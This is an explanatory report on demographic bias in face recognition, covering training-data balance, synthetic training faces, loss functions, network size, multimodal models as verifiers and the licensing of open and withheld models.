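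To find the best mix, Gwilliam and colleagues compared 89 training sets, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. They measured bias as the variance in accuracy between four groups (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian). Training on a set with 30% African people and 23.3% from each other group gave a lower variance than training on an equal split, with the same overall accuracy of about 75%. In another part of the study, training on African faces alone also gave less bias than training on a balanced set. The lowest variance of all came from a set that was 25% African and 75% Asian.

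These results count against the idea that equal shares are always best, but they do not establish a better split. With 88 alternatives to the equal split, a few would probably have beaten it by luck. Each network also learned from only 90,000 photographs and got about a quarter of the test pairs wrong. A low variance is easier to achieve when a network does badly on everyone.

An uneven training set does not always put the smaller group at a disadvantage. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) reports tests of a network trained on VGGFace2, which is about three-quarters Caucasian. The distance between the network's average genuine and impostor scores, measured in units of the scores' spread, was at least as large for African-American people as for Caucasian people. Even with good separation, error rates at a shared threshold can still differ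 between groups. Grother and colleagues cited a study of four algorithms on US mugshots in which African Americans had more false matches than white people but fewer false non-matches.

Balancing the sexes in training data has been no more successful. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes an experiment in which Albiero and colleagues trained networks on parts of VGGFace2 and MS1MV2 with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of photographs of each. They tested the networks on four demographic groups, including African-American, Caucasian and Asian people. According to Kotwal and Marcel, balancing did not help reduce the accuracy gap between women and men.

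The size of the training set seems to improve accuracy more than its balance does. *DenseFace* compares open models trained on large, skewed sets with models trained on BUPT-Balancedface, and finds that accuracy varied between groups by a similar amount or less in the models trained on skewed sets. Wang and Deng's two sets also differed in size, with 2 million photographs in the skewed one and 1.3 million in the balanced one. The same type of network made fewer errors on three of the four groups when trained on the skewed set. Its error rate on African faces was only about 0.1 percentage points higher, although the ratio between its highest and lowest group error rates was larger.

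The evidence favours helping an under-represented group by adding people from that group to the training set while keeping everyone else. The racial mix of a training set is not enough to predict an open model's disparities, and a set advertised as balanced does not guarantee equal error rates.

### What a head count leaves out

A dataset can include the same number of people from two groups but very different photographs of them. Gwilliam and colleagues found that faces in BUPT-Balancedface fill more of the picture for Asian and Indian people than for the other two groups. In the test photographs, face sizes were similar for all four groups. The network therefore learned Asian and Indian faces from pictures that were less like the test photographs.

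Test sets have the same problem. Wu (2023) found in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* that collections described as fair or balanced were not balanced on other factors known to affect accuracy. Brightness and head pose are two such factors, according to Kotwal and Marcel. Most of the experiments above used Racial Faces in the Wild. Wang and colleagues checked that pose, age and sex were similar across its four groups, but darker or blurrier photographs in one group could still make a network look biased.

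Poor image quality can also widen an existing disparity. Wang and Deng trained two 50-layer networks on their balanced set, then added blur and noise to the test photographs. As the photographs got worse, accuracy fell for both African and Caucasian faces, and the gap between the two groups grew. Cavazos and colleagues similarly found that racial bias increased with the difficulty of the pairs.

*Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) reports that training a compact network on low-resolution images did not consistently reduce the differences between groups. The researchers tested the network on faces they had shrunk to between 56 and 7 pixels and then enlarged. African faces had the highest FMR at every resolution, and the FMR for Caucasian faces was always far below the geometric mean of the groups.

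Skin reflectance affects match scores as well as face detection. Cavazos and colleagues described a 2019 test in which 363 people used eleven commercial systems. People with darker skin took longer to photograph and had lower genuine scores on all eleven. Lower genuine scores can explain extra false non-matches, but not the higher FMRs that NIST finds even on good portraits.

*Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced* (2024) tested whether changing the training data could remove the effect of beards and moustaches on accuracy. The researchers varied the amount of facial hair in the training photographs while keeping the same people. Even when the training set was perfectly balanced for facial hair, it had a significant effect on accuracy for both African-American and Caucasian men.

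A beard hides the jaw and a fringe hides the forehead, so the matcher has less of the face to compare. If it gives two bearded strangers a higher similarity score than two clean-shaven ones, a group in which beards are common will have more false matches, regardless of its share of the training set. Long hair and headscarves could have similar effects for women. A dataset labelled only by race or sex does not record these differences in dress and grooming.

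### Generating faces to order

Training on synthetic faces could avoid both the legal problems of scraped photographs and their uneven demographic make-up. A developer can generate any number of fictional people from any group, and nobody has to consent because none of these people exist. Korshunov, Kotwal and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of accuracy and bias in face recognition trained with synthetic data*, tested how well this works.

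The researchers first wrote prompts for two text-to-image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. The prompts covered seven age groups, four races and two sexes. With each generator, the researchers made 200 faces for each of the 56 combinations, or 11,200 faces per generator. They randomly varied details such as glasses, lighting and background so that these would not be tied to any one group.

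A matcher also has to learn how the same face changes from one photograph to the next, so it needs more than one picture of each person. A second set of generators took each invented face and produced 8 to 32 more pictures meant to show the same person in other poses and settings. To keep the identity constant, one of these generators, Arc2Face, computes an embedding of the original face and generates new pictures to match it.

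Korshunov and colleagues then trained the same 50-layer network on each synthetic set and on two sets of real photographs. Each set had 10,000 to 11,000 people. The table shows accuracy on Racial Faces in the Wild, with one threshold for all groups.

| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real: 10,000 people from WebFace260M | 81.80 | 84.20 | 90.12 | 85.12 | 3.03 |
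| Real: CASIA-WebFace | 87.40 | 85.07 | 92.13 | 87.60 | 2.56 |
| Synthetic, unbalanced: DCFace | 73.33 | 79.38 | 86.22 | 82.00 | 4.67 |
| Synthetic, balanced: Stable Diffusion, mixed methods | 74.60 | 74.58 | 77.18 | 75.43 | 1.06 |
| Synthetic, balanced: Stable Diffusion, 24 images per person | 78.17 | 78.45 | 81.42 | 77.73 | 1.45 |

Training on balanced synthetic faces gave the smallest differences between groups, which Korshunov and colleagues saw as promising for reducing bias. But accuracy was lower for every group than with real photographs. The error rate for African faces was 25.4% with the fairest synthetic set, compared with 18.2% with the WebFace260M subset. The gap between groups narrowed because accuracy fell even further for Caucasian faces.

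The prompts asked for white, Black, East Asian and Hispanic faces, but not Indian ones. Networks trained on the Stable Diffusion sets still did about as well on Indian faces as on Black and Asian ones, which complicates the case for balance. The generators may have drawn some people who looked Indian anyway, or the networks may have transferred what they learned from other groups.

The synthetic sets fell further behind on harder photographs. On IJB-C, a test set that mixes still photographs and video frames, the network trained on WebFace260M faces wrongly rejected 10.5% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 1 in 10,000. The network trained on a Stable Diffusion set with 16 images per person rejected 31.1%. Using 24 images per person raised the rate to 73.0%, although it improved accuracy on the easier benchmarks. Real photographs did not guarantee a low rate either, as the network trained on CASIA-WebFace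 rejected 84.1%.

The synthetic people were probably too similar to one another. Korshunov and colleagues used a separate network and found that each synthetic person had a closer lookalike in the set than real people usually have. A network trained on such faces may learn less about the features that distinguish one real person from another.

*SynthFaces*, a newer balanced collection, also yields less accurate models. A network trained on an early version with 500,000 images averaged 76.4% on five standard benchmarks. It reached 91.3% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, where good open models score above 99%. The researchers attributed the low scores to an earlier stage of training.

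Synthetic faces also depend on the scraped photographs they are meant to replace. Arc2Face was trained on WebFace260M's cleaned photographs, and its embeddings come from a face recognition model trained on the same images. Korshunov and colleagues warned that generators can pass on biases from the real data they were trained on. A company that trains only on synthetic faces avoids storing real people's photographs itself, but it still relies on photographs that someone else collected.

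### The 2026 synthetic-data competition

Chettaoui and colleagues organised a competition to test how well a pretrained network could learn face recognition from synthetic faces. All the teams began with CLIP, a general-purpose OpenAI model trained on captioned pictures from the internet, and could adapt it using only synthetic faces. One track supplied about 3 million images of 35,000 invented people, and the other supplied 250,000 images of 5,000. Of the 28 teams that registered, four submitted working models.

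The organisers made the faces with a method called IDPerturb. It shifts the embedding of one identity slightly in many directions and uses an image generator to draw a face for each shifted version. The pictures vary more than they would if they all came from one embedding, but still resemble the same person.

| Accuracy on Racial Faces in the Wild | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Worst errors ÷ best |
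|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before adaptation | 70.75 | 69.73 | 79.32 | 68.98 | 1.5 |
| Organisers' baseline, 3 million images | 85.23 | 85.42 | 91.52 | 86.12 | 1.7 |
| Winner, 3 million images | 90.82 | 89.78 | 95.08 | 91.13 | 2.1 |
| Winner, 250,000 images | 86.60 | 87.38 | 93.18 | 88.52 | 2.0 |

Adaptation made the model far more accurate for every group. The winner with 3 million images, a team from Vilnius University and the company Neurotechnology, cut the error rate for African faces from 29.3% to 9.2%. The accuracy gap between the best and worst groups roughly halved, from 10.3 percentage points to 5.3. Chettaoui and colleagues therefore called this model both the fairest and the most accurate in its track. It was the least fair when measured by the ratio of error rates, because errors fell by a larger proportion for Caucasian faces than for the other groups.

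On IJB-C, synthetic faces gave better results than a real training set of the same size. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the organisers' baseline wrongly rejected 16.9% of genuine pairs when adapted with the real photographs in CASIA-WebFace and 11.8% when adapted with synthetic images from IDPerturb. With WebFace4M, a much larger real set, it rejected 6.6%. The winning team reached 7.5% with 3 million synthetic images and a more thorough method of adaptation.

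Wang and Deng's 2019 network was much smaller than the 2026 winner but more accurate on all four groups, with 93.98% accuracy on African faces. It was trained on 1.3 million real photographs in BUPT-Balancedface. Some of these came from the same celebrity collection as the test photographs, which may have helped, although Wang and Deng had removed people who appeared in both.

Every model in the competition was most accurate on Caucasian faces. Chettaoui and colleagues attributed this to biases that CLIP acquired in its original training and that synthetic faces only partly corrected. Their explanation is plausible, since CLIP already had a large accuracy gap before adaptation. But some of the remaining gap may come from the test photographs, because networks trained without CLIP, including one trained without any white faces, also did well on the Caucasian pairs in this test.

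## Network size, training objective and general-purpose models

Two developers can train on the same photographs and produce quite different matchers if they choose different networks or training objectives. The training objective, or loss, is the number that training minimizes. Most open models use one of a few published losses, so outsiders can examine how these choices affect different groups.

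### How the ArcFace loss works

Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, trained a network by making it name the person in each photograph. The network turns the photograph into an embedding of 512 numbers. A temporary final layer holds another list of 512 numbers for each person in the training set. That list acts as the person's centre, the point around which all of their embeddings should gather. For one photograph of person y, the loss is

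L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) ÷ ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

- θ_y is the angle between the embedding and the right person's centre.
- θ_j is the angle to the centre of another person, j, and Σ adds up the terms for everyone else in the training set.
- m is the margin, an extra angle of 0.5 radians (about 29°) that applies only to the right person.
- s is a scale factor of 64, which makes small differences in angle matter a great deal.

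The fraction in square brackets is the probability that the network assigns to the correct person. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

Suppose an embedding lies 40° from its own centre and 70° from the only other centre nearby. Without the margin, the probability assigned to the right answer would be almost 100%, and the network would learn nothing more from the photograph. The margin makes the 40° count as 69°, which lowers the probability to about 80%, so training keeps pulling the embedding towards its own centre and away from the other one. In Deng and colleagues' training runs, the angle to the correct centre fell from around 90° to around 30°. After training, the developer discards the centres and keeps the network.

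### How AdaFace adjusts for image quality

ArcFace uses the same margin for every photograph. Kim, Jain and Liu (2022) pointed out in *AdaFace* that some training photographs are too degraded for anyone to identify. If training emphasises these photographs, the network will learn to use other clues, such as clothing colour or image resolution. AdaFace avoids this by adjusting the margin according to image quality.

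It estimates quality from the length of the embedding before normalisation, because clear images tend to produce longer embeddings. In a sample of 1,534 training images, length had a correlation of 0.52 with a standard quality score. The estimate, q, is

q = 0.33 × (length − average length) ÷ standard deviation of lengths

with a minimum of −1 and a maximum of 1. AdaFace then replaces s·cos(θ_y + m) in the ArcFace formula with

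s·(cos(θ_y − m·q) − m·q − m)

and sets m to 0.4. For a very poor image (q = −1), this is the ArcFace formula with a slightly smaller margin. For an average image (q = 0), it subtracts 0.4 from the cosine, as an older loss called CosFace does. For a very clear image (q = 1), it shrinks the angle but subtracts 0.8 from the cosine.

With these changes, AdaFace gives difficult photographs more weight than easy ones when the images are clear, and less when they are poor. If the network is equally confident about two photographs, the strength of the correction for each is proportional to sin(θ_y − m·q) ÷ sin θ_y. Among very clear images, this weight is 0.70 for a photograph 60° from its centre and 0.99 for one 100° away. Among very poor images, the weights are 1.15 and 0.85.

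Kim and colleagues compared the ArcFace and AdaFace losses on IJB-C, the test set of still photographs and video frames, at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000. With 100-layer networks trained on MS1MV2, the false non-match rate (FNMR) was 3.97% for ArcFace and 3.11% for AdaFace. With WebFace4M, a cleaner and newer training set, the rates were 2.84% and 2.61%. Changing the training set therefore lowered ArcFace's FNMR by 1.13 percentage points, compared with 0.86 points from switching to AdaFace on MS1MV2.

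### Whether these losses favour some groups

Both losses average over photographs, so in a training set that is 84.5% Caucasian, the network can usually reduce the average most by getting better at Caucasian faces, even though neither formula includes race or sex.

The scale factor may add to this effect. At a scale of 64, another person's centre at 60° contributes over a billion times as much to the loss as one at 80°, so only the closest lookalikes matter. A person from a group that is rare in the training set has few lookalikes there, so the loss on her photographs can fall almost to zero before the network has learned to tell her apart from strangers in the same group. This could be one reason Wang and Deng's network gave different Asian people such similar embeddings, but their measurements do not isolate the effect of the loss.

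One remedy is to give the disadvantaged group a different margin. Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) applied this method to eight networks in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*. The disparity between men and women fell in two networks and rose in six. But the training photographs were balanced by sex, so the experiment did not test whether different margins help a group that is rare in the training data.

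AdaFace could also disadvantage groups whose photographs are less clear. If cameras often underexpose dark skin, AdaFace may class some difficult photographs of dark-skinned people as unrecognizable, and the network would learn less from them. It could also help dark-skinned people by keeping the network from learning irrelevant clues. Kim and colleagues broke down their main results by image quality and did not report results by demographic group. In Geradts's forensic test, the newest open model used AdaFace and had the largest distortion between ancestry groups on synthetic video, but its network and training photographs also differed from those of the other models.

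A cleaner comparison would change only the loss. Dooley and colleagues came close to this by training 29 types of network with ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace, a loss that gives larger margins to images with longer embeddings. The best loss depended on the network. One type had its best combinations of accuracy and equality with ArcFace, and another with MagFace and CosFace. There is little evidence so far that any of these losses is consistently fairer, and this experiment did not include AdaFace.

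### InsightFace's large and small packs

The effect of network size is much clearer. InsightFace distributes its open models in packs that combine a face detector with a matcher. The matchers in its large pack, buffalo_l, and small pack, buffalo_s, were trained on the same photographs, the WebFace600K set. The small matcher is meant for phones and other devices with little memory.

| | Caucasian | African | South Asian | East Asian |
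|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large pack: genuine pairs accepted | 94.70% | 90.29% | 93.16% | 74.96% |
| Small pack: genuine pairs accepted | 80.45% | 69.45% | 73.39% | 51.03% |
| Large pack: FNMR | 5.30% | 9.71% | 6.84% | 25.04% |
| Small pack: FNMR | 19.55% | 30.55% | 26.61% | 48.97% |

The figures come from a test in *Masked Face Recognition Challenge* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2021). The test uses 1.6 million photographs of 242,143 people, who are not celebrities and so are unlikely to appear in the usual training sets. Each acceptance figure is the share of genuine pairs that the matcher accepts at an FMR of one in a million. The organisers keep the photographs private and run the models on their own server.

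The test appears to use a separate threshold for each group. With a single threshold, the overall acceptance rate would equal the average of the four groups, weighted by their numbers of genuine pairs. For the large pack, that average is 89.0%, but InsightFace reports 91.25%. The overall threshold must therefore be generally looser than the group thresholds. This is expected, since about 70% of the impostor pairs in the full test combine people from different groups, whom a matcher can easily tell apart.

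Using a separate threshold for each group hides any disparity in false matches and can change which error a group suffers. If photos of different East Asian people get unusually high similarity scores, the test needs a strict threshold for that group, which rejects many of their genuine pairs. A real system with one threshold for everyone would probably reject fewer East Asian users but accept more impostors posing as them.

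The gap in FNMR between African and Caucasian people widens from 4.4 percentage points with the large pack to 11.0 with the small one, but the ratio of their FNMRs falls from 1.83 to 1.56. The ratio alone makes the small pack look fairer, although it wrongly rejects African people more than three times as often as the large pack.

InsightFace tells developers that gaps between groups widen as models get smaller, which is true when the gaps are measured in percentage points. It also lists the large pack's matcher among models that typically stay within a few percentage points across groups, but its own results show a gap of almost 20 points between Caucasian and East Asian people.

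The packs' matchers differ in network type as well as size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. The large one is a 50-layer ResNet, a common design in which each block of layers adds a correction to the output of the block before it. The small one is a compact design for mobile devices. Deng and colleagues' competition report compares sizes more cleanly, using four ResNets trained on Glint360K with ArcFace.

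| Layers | Caucasian FNMR | African FNMR | East Asian FNMR | African − Caucasian | African ÷ Caucasian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 19.4% | 31.8% | 52.2% | 12.3 points | 1.64 |
| 34 | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.4% | 8.7 points | 1.77 |
| 50 | 8.4% | 14.7% | 33.2% | 6.3 points | 1.76 |
| 100 | 5.7% | 10.5% | 27.5% | 4.8 points | 1.84 |

Much as in the packs, larger networks made fewer errors for every group and narrowed the gap in percentage points, while the ratio mostly rose. On a separate set of people aged 2 to 16, the FNMR at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 also fell, from 51.9% with 18 layers to 24.8% with 100.

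East Asian people had the highest FNMR in every row, and this persists in more accurate models. HyperAI's *Face Recognition On Mfr* lists results on this test for a model trained with Partial FC, a published training method. The model's FNMR was 1.2% for Caucasian people, 1.9% for African people and 10.0% for East Asian people. Under-representation of East Asian people in the training data may be one reason, but their photographs in the test could also be harder to match, and outsiders cannot inspect them.

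### A search for fairer networks

Dooley and colleagues argued that bias is inherent in network designs, and that developers should search for a fair design before they try to correct an unfair one. They began with 355 training runs on photographs from CelebA and VGGFace2, using 29 types of network, three loss functions and various training settings.

The study measured identification, not verification. A network made an error when the photograph it placed closest to a given one showed somebody else. The disparity was the difference between men and women in the average number of photographs of other people that were closer than one of the right person. Among networks with error rates below 30%, accuracy and disparity were only weakly correlated (0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2), so the most accurate network was not necessarily the fairest.

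The researchers then used software to search for new network designs. They started from the Dual Path Network, which had done well on both datasets, and allowed nine options for each of three operations in its repeating block, giving 729 possible designs. The software also selected the loss, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment). It trained many combinations briefly and the promising ones for longer, searching for designs with both low error and low disparity.

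| Network | Training set | Error | Disparity between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| New design 680 | CelebA | 3.22% | 1.96 |
| New design 000 | CelebA | 3.25% | 2.18 |
| ArcFace baseline | CelebA | 11.30% | 4.6 |
| New design 301 | VGGFace2 | 3.66% | 0.23 |
| Dual Path Network | VGGFace2 | 3.56% | 0.27 |
| Swin, a transformer | VGGFace2 | 5.47% | 0.38 |

The gain on CelebA looks large, but its size is uncertain because the paper also reports a 4.35% error rate for the ArcFace baseline. On VGGFace2, the new design had a slightly smaller disparity than the network it started from but made slightly more errors.

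Dooley and colleagues obtained the paper's most striking figure, a disparity of 0.03, by deliberately mislabelling some of design 000's training photographs of the sex on which the network was more accurate. Its error rate rose from 3.25% to 5.20%. The same treatment raised the error rates of the other two new CelebA designs to about 12% and more than doubled their disparities. Luck may therefore explain much of the near-zero result.

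Some evidence suggests that the new designs represent faces differently. Dooley and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess a person's sex from the last layer of each network. It was right 70% of the time with design 301 and 86% to 91% with three Dual Path Networks. They also reported that their designs had smaller disparities by race and age than existing networks, although they had considered only sex in their search.

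These results don't show that a new design would improve a leading open model. Design 301 scored 96.63% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, while even the 18-layer ResNet in the competition scored 99.77%. The search also did not measure false matches at a fixed threshold. Later evidence suggests that design may matter less among well-trained models. In Geradts's 2026 test on FairFace, the ratio of the highest group false match rate to the lowest was similar for all seven open models, although the models also differed in their training data.

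### Open face transformers

Most of the open models discussed so far apply small filters to neighbouring pixels, layer after layer. A transformer cuts the image into patches and learns which ones to compare, so it can relate distant parts of the face from the first layer. Some transformers also use the positions of landmarks such as the eyes and mouth. The newest open model in Geradts's test does this with a method called KP-RPE, which Kim, Jain and Liu (2025) describe in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*.

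LVFace is a family of open face transformers in four sizes. According to PyPI, the Python package index, the smallest accepts 96.67% of genuine pairs on IJB-C at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, and the next size up accepts 97.31%. Both were trained on Glint360K, as were the ResNets in the competition. The 100-layer ResNet accepted 97.32%, almost the same as the second LVFace model, and its file is smaller (249 MB against 304 MB). The smallest LVFace model (77 MB) did slightly better than the 34-layer ResNet (130 MB).

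Small transformers may thus improve accuracy on phones, where the small InsightFace pack does badly. These scores do not show whether all groups would benefit. In Dooley and colleagues' experiments, the Swin transformer made more errors and had a larger disparity than the Dual Path Network, but the training sets were small.

### General-purpose models as verifiers

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text, so a developer can ask it whether two photographs show the same person. Öztürk and colleagues tested nine open multimodal models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model for a number from 0 to 100 and used it as a similarity score. They excluded one model from the analysis because it gave only two different scores.

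FaceLLM-8B was the most accurate model and the only one its developers had adapted for faces. Its equal error rate was 5.13% on IJB-C and 29.46% on Racial Faces in the Wild.

| FaceLLM-8B, equal error rate | African | Caucasian | East Asian | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-C | 4.65% | 5.53% | 4.31% | 3.98% |
| Racial Faces in the Wild | 35.25% | 27.87% | 21.23% | 29.13% |

Öztürk and colleagues attributed the difference in accuracy to the number of images. IJB-C has an average of about 20 images or video frames for each side of a comparison, and they averaged the model's outputs over every possible pairing. Racial Faces in the Wild had fewer than four per side. The deliberately difficult pairs in that test probably contributed too.

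The group with the highest equal error rate also differed between datasets. On IJB-C, it was Caucasian people in five of the eight models, while on Racial Faces in the Wild it was African people in all eight. The Racial Faces in the Wild result is much stronger because it rests on 6,000 pairs per group and the gaps are large. The sample from IJB-C had only 670 to 800 comparisons for each of the three smaller groups, so FaceLLM-8B's difference of 0.9 percentage points between Caucasian and African people could easily be chance.

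Calculating an equal error rate separately for each group understates the disparity in a real system, which applies one threshold to everyone. At a single threshold on Racial Faces in the Wild, FaceLLM-8B's false match rate was 4.8 times as high for the worst group as for the best. The published figures imply that it accepted roughly 60% of impostor pairs in the worst group and 13% in the best.

Larger models were more accurate here as well. On IJB-C, the equal error rate of Qwen2-VL fell from 33.69% with 2 billion parameters to 8.54% with 7 billion. The gap between the highest and lowest group FMRs narrowed from 10.3 to 5.7 percentage points, while the ratio between them rose from 1.35 to 2.38. The ResNets showed a similar pattern, although part of the rise in the ratio comes from the larger model's lower overall FMR.

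None of the tested models would be a sensible replacement for a dedicated matcher. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000 on IJB-C, FaceLLM-8B accepted only 24% of genuine pairs, whereas the 100-layer ResNet accepted 97% at the stricter rate of 1 in 10,000. Four of the eight models could not reach an FMR of 1 in 1,000 because they produced too few distinct scores for such a strict threshold. Testing one model on 10,000 comparisons took about 20 days on a high-end graphics processor, while the ResNet needs about 7 milliseconds per face. Öztürk and colleagues left models with more than 13 billion parameters for later work, so their results are weak evidence about today's largest systems.

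### What vendors do differently

Outsiders cannot check how much of the lead held by InsightFace's closed models comes from more data and how much comes from unpublished loss functions and training methods. The competition provides a rough guide, because Deng and colleagues kept the training photographs the same and reported results for several network sizes.

| Reduction in FNMR | All | Caucasian | African | South Asian | East Asian |
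|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More photographs: 17 million instead of 5.1 million | 40% | 48% | 44% | 45% | 27% |
| Larger network: 100 layers instead of 50 | 28% | 32% | 29% | 31% | 17% |
| Better methods: a competition entry instead of the organisers' ResNet | 25% | 33% | 33% | 35% | 15% |

The first row compares 100-layer ResNets, and the second compares ResNets trained on the larger set. The competition entry in the third row was also trained on the larger set, and was almost the same size and speed as the organisers' 100-layer ResNet, so its advantage came from the entrant's training methods or changes to the network. Adding photographs helped most, but the same number of training passes then took more than three times as much computation.

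*WebFace260M* (2021) also suggests that training data matters. It reports that a standard 100-layer ResNet trained on 42 million photographs accepted 97.70% of genuine pairs on IJB-C at an FMR of 1 in 10,000. This reduced errors by nearly 40% compared with the best published results, without a new type of network. InsightFace, which publishes many of its designs, came fourth in NIST's verification test in April 2021. It could therefore compete with the leading vendors, though its entry may not have been one of its open models.

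Vendors probably get most of their lead from data and computation, and a smaller part from unpublished methods. All three changes in the table helped African people about as much as Caucasian people in relative terms, but helped East Asian people considerably less. A vendor could therefore use a larger training set, a larger network and better methods and still be much less accurate for one group.

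## Licences, withheld models and missing updates

A team that has trained a strong matcher can release a weaker model and sell the strong one, or use the strong one only to enter competitions. The licence on a released model determines who may use it in a product.

### What InsightFace gives away and what it sells

InsightFace publishes its code under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, but its trained models are free only for non-commercial research. The same rule covers weights that users download by hand and those that its Python library downloads automatically. A company that wants to use buffalo_l in a product has to buy a licence. InsightFace's *Face Recognition Model Licensing* offers such licences for the published packs and also advertises more accurate closed models.

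The free packs help sell the paid models. InsightFace's *Face Analysis Services & Licensing for Enterprise* advertises more than 20 million downloads of the Python package alongside its paid plans. In its guide to choosing a model, InsightFace recommends the closed models to customers whose fairness audits require a smaller gap between the best and worst demographic groups. If that advice is sound, users who cannot pay get a model that is less accurate and performs less equally across demographic groups.

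According to InsightFace's *Private Recognition Model Evaluation*, approved business and research teams can test the closed models remotely before buying a licence, but they do not receive the weights. They may also have to sign an agreement with confidentiality terms, which could prevent researchers from publishing error rates by demographic group.

### The NIST entry that nobody can download

On 18 April 2021, InsightFace announced that it had placed fourth in NIST's verification test, and that October it announced first place on the test's visa photographs. *Who Has the Best Face Recognition*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, named "the open-source project InsightFace" among the top performers. Readers could easily conclude that anyone can download the models that earned these rankings.

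InsightFace almost certainly never released its April 2021 NIST entry. Its news log up to April 2023 lists a new page of models in August 2021 and the addition of a mobile network and a 50-layer network to the Python library that September, but no release of a NIST entry. InsightFace now tells prospective buyers that its closed models are the ones that consistently rank near the top at NIST. This fits the log, although the statement does not name the 2021 entry.

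Many of the methods behind such entries are public. InsightFace said it used the published Partial FC method for the October result. *WebFace260M* describes its team's NIST entry in detail. The entry, a 200-layer network trained with the ArcFace loss on 42 million photographs, came third among 430 submissions. But a developer would still need the photographs and a great deal of computation to reproduce the model from the description.

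Speed may be another reason to withhold a competition model. The WebFace260M entry took about 1.3 seconds per image, just under NIST's limit of 1.5 seconds. A network designed to use most of that time would be too slow for many products.

Some unreleased models may just be late. In August 2025, ByteDance's *LVFace* released four face transformers trained on Glint360K and listed a fifth trained on the larger WebFace42M dataset. The fifth had no scores or download link, only a note that it would come soon. The developer Mowshon later offered copies of only the first four in *LVFace ONNX Weights for Python*.

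### Weights a company may use without paying

Permissive licences such as MIT, BSD and Apache-2.0 let a company use and sell software if it meets a few conditions, such as keeping the copyright notice. UniFace, a free face-analysis library, distributes 62 weight files and lists the licences of their original sources, though the terms for 11 of them are unresolved. LocalAI's *face-detect-gguf* offers commercial users OpenCV's detector and matcher as an alternative to the InsightFace packs. The table combines the two lists and adds LVFace.

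| Weights | Component | Stated licence | Free commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFace, from OpenCV | Matcher | Apache-2.0 | Yes |
| YuNet, from OpenCV | Detector | Apache-2.0 | Yes |
| AdaFace, two sizes | Matcher | MIT | Yes, if the training data allow it |
| EdgeFace, four sizes | Matcher | BSD | Yes, if the training data allow it |
| RetinaFace, seven versions | Detector | MIT | Uncertain because of the training data |
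| SphereFace and MobileFace | Matchers | MIT for the code | Doubtful because of the training data |
| YOLOv5-Face, three sizes | Detector | GPL-3.0 | Possible, with obligations |
| ArcFace and SCRFD, from InsightFace | Matcher and detector | Non-commercial research | No |
| LVFace, four sizes | Matcher | Contradictory | Unclear |

The GPL requires anyone who distributes a program derived from GPL software to release its source code under the same licence. UniFace notes that how this applies to model weights is unsettled, and recommends that companies get advice before including such weights in a closed product.

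A permissive licence may also not cover the photographs used to train a model. InsightFace distributes the MS1MV2 training set for non-commercial research only and extends that restriction to models trained on it. UniFace therefore treats the licence for its SphereFace and MobileFace weights as unresolved, although the accompanying code is under the MIT licence. RetinaFace has a similar problem because its developers trained it on WIDER FACE, a collection published for non-commercial research.

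AdaFace needs the same check because Kim and colleagues trained versions of it on MS1MV2 and on WebFace4M. A company has to find out which dataset was used for the file it downloads. UniFace leaves it to lawyers to decide whether a dataset's terms legally bind someone who downloads only the weights.

### Little evidence about the free matchers

SFace has the clearest commercial terms of the matchers in the table, but there seem to be no published results for it by demographic group. LocalAI checked that its converted copy produces almost exactly the same embeddings as the original, so the copy will have whatever biases the original has. SFace dates from December 2021, so it is older than several of the open models that researchers have tested for bias.

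AdaFace is better documented. It was among the best systems in the *CounterFace* test on synthetic faces, and Geradts included a newer version in his forensic comparison. UniFace does not list that version, which used a transformer, so his results may not apply to the files a company would download there.

Licences partly explain the gap in the evidence. Researchers can use InsightFace's weights without paying, and many published tests of open models cover ArcFace. A company that respects the licence but cannot afford to pay must use another matcher, possibly one that nobody has tested for bias. It would need to run its own bias test before relying on SFace, for example.

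### LVFace's contradictory licence

ByteDance released the LVFace code under the MIT licence, with no limit on commercial use. In the next sentence of its licence statement, it says the downloaded models "follow the above license policy (which is for non-commercial research purposes only)", but the policy above is the MIT licence.

The contradiction is probably a copying mistake. InsightFace's licence statement contains almost the same two sentences, separated by a third that restricts the training data and models to non-commercial research. ByteDance's developers, who thank InsightFace for its support, probably adapted the text and left out the middle sentence. If so, they meant to forbid commercial use of the weights. A June 2026 copy of the LVFace instructions still contained the contradiction.

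Mowshon noticed that the official repository is also labelled MIT and advised users to ask the developers for clarification. Other sites give only the label. For example, Mixpeek's model catalogue entry *LVFace* lists the licence as MIT. A developer who filters a catalogue for commercially usable models could choose LVFace without seeing the restriction.

InsightFace's own weights also circulate under misleading labels. The developer elismasilva, in *image-tools*, labelled a whole collection Apache-2.0 but stated in the description that the InsightFace models are for non-commercial research only. Jung made the terms clearer in *License for Pretrained SCRFD Models* by putting his own conversion work under the MIT licence and quoting InsightFace's restriction on the weights.

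Even developers who look for usable weights can struggle to find them. In *Face recognition without using Insightface models*, a thread on the chip maker Hailo's forum, a developer asked for models he could use in a commercial product. Someone suggested two models, but he believed InsightFace's non-commercial terms covered both, so he asked again.

### How quickly face recognition improves

Older algorithms can fail on pairs that newer ones match easily. In Grother's comparison of two photographs of John Lennon, both 2014 algorithms missed a match that the 2024 and 2025 algorithms made. About 1 in 500 impostor pairs would score at least as high as the Lennon pair with NEC's 2014 algorithm, and 48% would with Cogent's. One pair of photographs cannot measure average progress, but it illustrates the risk of keeping old software.

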